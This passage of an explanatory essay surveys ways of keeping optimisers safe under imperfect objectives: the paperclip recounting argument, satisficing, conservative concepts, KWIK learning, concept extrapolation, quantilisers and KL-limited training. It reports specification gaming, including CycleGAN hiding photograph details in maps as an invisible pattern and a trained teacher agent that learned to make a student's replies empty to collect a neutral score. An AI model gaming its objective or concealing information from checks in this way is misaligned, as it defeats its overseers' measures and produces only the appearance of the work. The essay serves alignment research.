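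Such an experiment should include a score that combines form and function, because that can fail too. In 2017, Casey Chu and colleagues studied CycleGAN, a system that turned aerial photographs into maps and back again. Its training required that the map look like a map and that the system could rebuild the original photograph from it. The second requirement was supposed to ensure that the map recorded what was on the ground. The system met both requirements by hiding details of the photograph in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. In one example, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the rebuilt photograph, although that part of the map looked plain grey.

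## Using a definition known to be imperfect

Every kind of definition so far has accepted some objects that its designers would reject. The designers can keep improving the definition, or assume that some errors will remain and change how the machine uses it. The 2016 research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, surveys several ways to keep a system's behaviour acceptable even when its objective doesn't quite match what people want.

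The methods are easier to compare on a single task. An office needs 1,000 paperclips, and a machine will bend them from whatever wire is in a warehouse. The machine's classifier is nearly always right about office supplies, but nobody has noticed that it accepts clips made of wire too soft to grip paper. Soft wire takes less energy to bend than steel, so a machine that tries to save energy will choose it.

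### Asking for only 1,000

A fixed target, such as 1,000 paperclips, limits the damage from a bad definition. If the machine gains nothing from making a 1,001st clip, the worst direct result of the flaw is 1,000 useless clips instead of a planet full of them. But the machine can never be certain that it has made 1,000.

Let the score be 1 if at least 1,000 clips exist and 0 otherwise, so that the expected score is the probability that they exist. After its first count, the machine thinks there is a 1% chance that it has fallen short without noticing. If each recount, with any shortfall made up, cuts that chance to a tenth, recount number n adds

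0.9 × 10^−(n+1)

to the expected score. The first recount adds 0.009 and the tenth adds about 0.00000000001. The gain never reaches zero, and nothing else affects the score, so the machine keeps counting and builds better instruments to count with. Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he pointed out that an AI may always give some probability to having hallucinated the paperclips.

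Bostrom also suggested *satisficing*, which means accepting any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 99.9% chance of success. As Taylor and colleagues explain, this works if the system considers an easy plan first. But the first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which also has a more than 99.9% chance of producing 1,000. Bostrom acknowledges this flaw.

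The designers could deduct points for the machine's effort. If they deducted a millionth of a point for every recount, the machine would stop after four, because the fifth would add only 0.0000009. People stop counting for much the same reason, since they have other things to do. However, penalising effort would also restore the machine's preference for whatever is easiest to make, which in this warehouse is the soft clip.

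A deadline avoids that drawback. If the score depends only on the clips that exist at noon, nothing the machine does after noon can change it. The machine might still go to extremes before noon, and soft clips would still count towards the 1,000.

### Staying close to known examples

Taylor and colleagues imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make screwdrivers. They want a fairly average screwdriver, not a tiny one that is cheaper to make. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may well accept tiny screwdrivers. The narrowest rule accepts only the original 10,000, and the system can't copy any of them as precisely as it scanned them. A *conservative concept* lies between these extremes. It excludes highly unusual objects but still accepts ordinary new ones.

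For paperclips, the rule might require a new clip to fall within the middle 99% of known clips on every measurement. If the measurements include both shape and grip, the soft clip fails on grip, and the designers never have to decide which of the two makes something a paperclip.

As in the clustering proposal, each added measurement excludes some good clips. If the measurements are independent, the share of ordinary new clips that pass all m of them is 0.99^m:

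| Measurements | Good clips that pass | Clips needed to get 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 1,052 |
| 100 | 37% | 2,732 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23 million |

A machine that aimed for the middle of every range would waste far fewer items, but only if it could control everything it measured. Taylor and colleagues note that a system may detect differences it cannot reproduce, such as the exact shade of paint on a screwdriver.

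The method also excludes new designs, as does a rule based on what people made before a certain date. A conservative concept trained on the paper clips of 1890 would have excluded the Gem, and one trained on the shapes of existing antennas would have excluded NASA's evolved antennas.

Leaving a measurement out of the rule is more dangerous than including an extra one, but the rule can't require new clips to match the known ones in every respect, because a clip made tomorrow will have a different date of manufacture. In their simplest case, Taylor and colleagues assume the system has detailed 3D scans, but a scan doesn't record hardness, so a soft clip of the right shape would pass. They suggest having a program find the important features, and warn that strange objects might fool that program too.

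Recent experiments suggest that a trained network can supply useful measurements. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. A *reward model*, a network trained to score answers, then picked the best. The researchers trained another network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It does this badly on unfamiliar answers, so its error shows how unusual an answer is. They subtracted this error from the reward:

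adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the reward alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose among 512 answers. With the penalty, it was 81.1% at 512.

The choice of features mattered a great deal. When the extra network had to reproduce a random network's features instead, accuracy at 512 never rose above 74.9%. The penalty moved one long, wrong answer from first out of 1,000 on reward to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it looked unusual. The penalty may therefore work partly by detecting format, which goes with correctness in this test but might not elsewhere.

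On a much harder set of reasoning problems, accuracy with 512 candidates was 1.7% using the reward alone, 11.0% using the reward and the penalty, and 22.1% using the penalty alone. When the classifier is bad enough, ignoring its score and choosing the most typical candidate works better.

A penalty for uncertainty can also help during training. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), language models trained with two other kinds of reward model began to deteriorate after about 600 steps. A model whose reward included the penalty stayed stable longer and reached the highest performance.

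### Asking when definitions disagree

Instead of choosing one definition, a system can keep every definition that fits its examples and ask a person when they conflict. Four simple rules about shape and grip all accept desk clips and reject coffee cups:

| Rule | Desk clip | Coffee cup | Soft clip | Plastic clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right shape | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Holds paper | Yes | No | No | Yes |
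| Both | Yes | No | No | No |
| Either | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The rules classify the soft clip differently, so the system asks whether it counts. Someone from the office tries it on a few sheets, sees them slide out and answers no, which eliminates "right shape" and "either". The two remaining rules differ on the plastic clamp, so asking about that leaves only one. The person has to handle the clip, because someone who saw only a photograph would probably say yes and eliminate the wrong rules.

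Taylor and colleagues describe a formal version called KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. The learner classifies an object only when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise answers "ambiguous". In the paperclip example, every correct reply eliminates at least one rule, so four rules require at most three questions. If the right rule is on the list, the system makes no mistakes.

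An optimiser with an imperfect definition often doesn't need to ask about disputed cases. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could include only the objects that are unambiguously positive. A planner that treated "ambiguous" as "no" would then avoid any plan that depended on a disputed case. It could make steel paperclips without settling whether a clip of frozen mercury, which grips paper only below −39 °C, is a paperclip. This works well when the clear cases are easy to produce. If the planner had only plastic, and it was disputed whether plastic clips counted, it would have to ask or stop.

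The main objection is that the right rule may not be on the list. If all four rules concerned shape and colour, they would all accept the soft clip, and the system would have no reason to ask. A search makes this worse, because it can look for objects that every rule wrongly accepts. If three classifiers each wrongly accept one design in 1,000, and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly accept only one design in a billion. If they were trained on the same photographs, the figure could be close to one in 1,000.

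Designers can add more varied rules, but this increases the number of questions. According to Taylor and colleagues, efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of rules. One variant handles some cases where no rule is exactly right, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for simple linear rules.

### Where the rival definitions come from

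Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the panguens, has worked on how a system could generate the rival definitions itself. He calls the general problem *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept sensibly when features that used to go together no longer do. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he describes a test that his company had recently published. The training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The system then receives images in which the word and the face conflict. To pass, it has to detect the conflict and produce more than one possible meaning for its labels.

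An even simpler test uses pairs of handwritten digits. A zero above a zero is labelled "zero", and a one above a one is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could sort the images equally well by the upper left curve of one zero, or by any of hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong's team found that unlabelled images can narrow down the possible features. If many of these images show a zero above a one, the system learns that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. If they instead show digits whose left and right halves don't match, it will consider different features.

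This partly answers the worry about missing rules. A machine that examined the warehouse's wire would find that some of it springs back and some does not, even if nobody had labelled any of it. It could then work out that an object can have the right shape or the right grip without the other, and ask which one matters. However, the method cannot reveal a difference that never appears in the unlabelled data, and an optimiser may produce the first object that shows it.

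Armstrong is hopeful about harder cases. Given videos of happy people, a system might conclude that its goal is to produce more such videos. He thinks designers could rule out that interpretation fairly easily. He expects the next most natural candidate to be real people being happy, which fits the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do. He says he believes this strongly but has not proved it.

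He also accepts that some concepts have several legitimate successors. "Temperature" once covered both how hot the air is and how hot it feels, which physics and neuroscience now treat separately. No amount of data would show which one the old word meant, so the designers would have to choose.

### Choosing at random from good plans

The methods so far change which objects count, whereas Jessica Taylor's proposal keeps the classifier unchanged and limits how hard the machine searches. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, the *quantiliser*. It starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the plans a human engineer might write for making 1,000 paperclips, weighted by how likely the engineer is to write each one. The quantiliser ranks these plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original weights.

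If D(a) is the probability that the engineer would choose plan a, the quantiliser chooses it with a probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the plan's hidden cost, meaning any harm that the score ignores, and assume that it is never negative. Adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The quantiliser's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the engineer's plans. If those plans cause £2 of unmeasured damage on average, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes at most £200 on average. The designers don't need to know what the damage is or where the classifier goes wrong.

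In the warehouse, suppose that one in 10,000 of the engineer's plans uses the soft wire and that this plan gets the highest score. The chance of choosing it depends on q:

| q | Plans in the top fraction, out of 10,000 | Chance of soft clips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the engineer) | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100% |

The best-of-n calculation gave the same 1% risk for 100 designs, but those designs came from everything the optimiser could build, whereas a quantiliser draws from what people would ordinarily do.

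This also deals with endless recounting. An engineer might plan a second count, but would hardly ever plan one that uses up the Earth, so such a plan stays very unlikely even at 100 times its ordinary probability. The same reasoning applies to a common objection to satisficing, that a satisficer might meet its target by building a maximiser. MIRI points out that a quantiliser would avoid this if building a maximiser were a bizarre action under the base distribution.

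The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the engineer has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a disastrous plan, q = 0.01 raises it to at most one in 10,000. If the engineer's chance is one in 100, the guarantee doesn't rule out certain disaster. Taylor and colleagues think the main difficulty is finding a base distribution in which a random action is safe and one from the top 1% is likely to succeed. Both conditions are easy to meet for making paperclips, because people do it every day. For a disease that nobody can cure, perhaps one ordinary plan in a billion would succeed. The designers would then need a q of about a billionth, which would allow up to about a billion times the expected harm of an ordinary plan.

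They would also have to apply the method to the whole plan at once. If the machine instead made ten separate choices with q = 0.01, it could make a particular sequence of actions up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as it was for the engineer.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also depends on which way the score errs. Quantilisers offer the best guarantee if there is a limit to how far the score can underestimate a plan. Without such a limit, the engineer's average might look safe only because a few plans have huge benefits that the score misses and that offset the harm from others. A quantiliser could then drop the beneficial plans and keep the harmful ones.

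Carey then tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. A car that was supposed to reach a finish line scored points for being further to the right, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, systems that maximised the score exploited it and did worse than quantilisers. But quantilisers clearly beat imitation of human play only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and the pinball, even though pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied. These results are consistent with LessWrong's *Quantilization*, which describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

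### When the base distribution is itself learned

Nobody has a list of every plan an engineer might write, so in practice the base distribution would come from a model trained to imitate people. Language model developers have used a similar safeguard, training a model for reward while penalising it for moving too far from an earlier model that imitates human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is less safe than it looks, because a careful imitator is uncertain what people would do in unfamiliar situations and so gives some probability to actions they would never take.

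If an engineer would never use soft wire, a quantiliser based on the engineer's actual behaviour would never choose it either, because its probability is zero. But an imitator that has never seen the engineer near soft wire might assign it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can multiply that probability by up to 100, so it could choose soft wire 10% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with a language model, Mixtral, that wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. They also limited how far it could depart from Mixtral over the whole conversation, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5 out of 1. With the looser of two limits, the agent learned to say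 nothing, and the student's replies were empty too.

The tighter limit produced a milder version of the same behaviour. That limit was roughly loose enough to let the agent adopt a habit that Mixtral would show in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often, so the agent probably stayed closer to Mixtral than to the teachers Mixtral was imitating. Another language model preferred Mixtral's own conversations to the agent's in 85% of comparisons under the tighter limit and 89% under the looser one.

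Their remedy applies ambiguity detection to actions. The system keeps several plausible models of the engineer and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it:

| Model of the engineer | Steel wire | Soft wire |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Lowest | 0.998 | 0 |

The lowest values add up to 0.998, and the remaining 0.002 is the probability that the system asks for help. If any of the models is correct, the system never makes an action more likely than the engineer would, so the quantiliser's guarantee holds again. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the need for help shrinks towards zero over time. But as with KWIK learning, one of the models has to be right, and nobody yet knows how to compute this kind of imitator efficiently for a realistic task. The researchers suggest approximating it with a collection of trained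 models, but are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers all the important possibilities.
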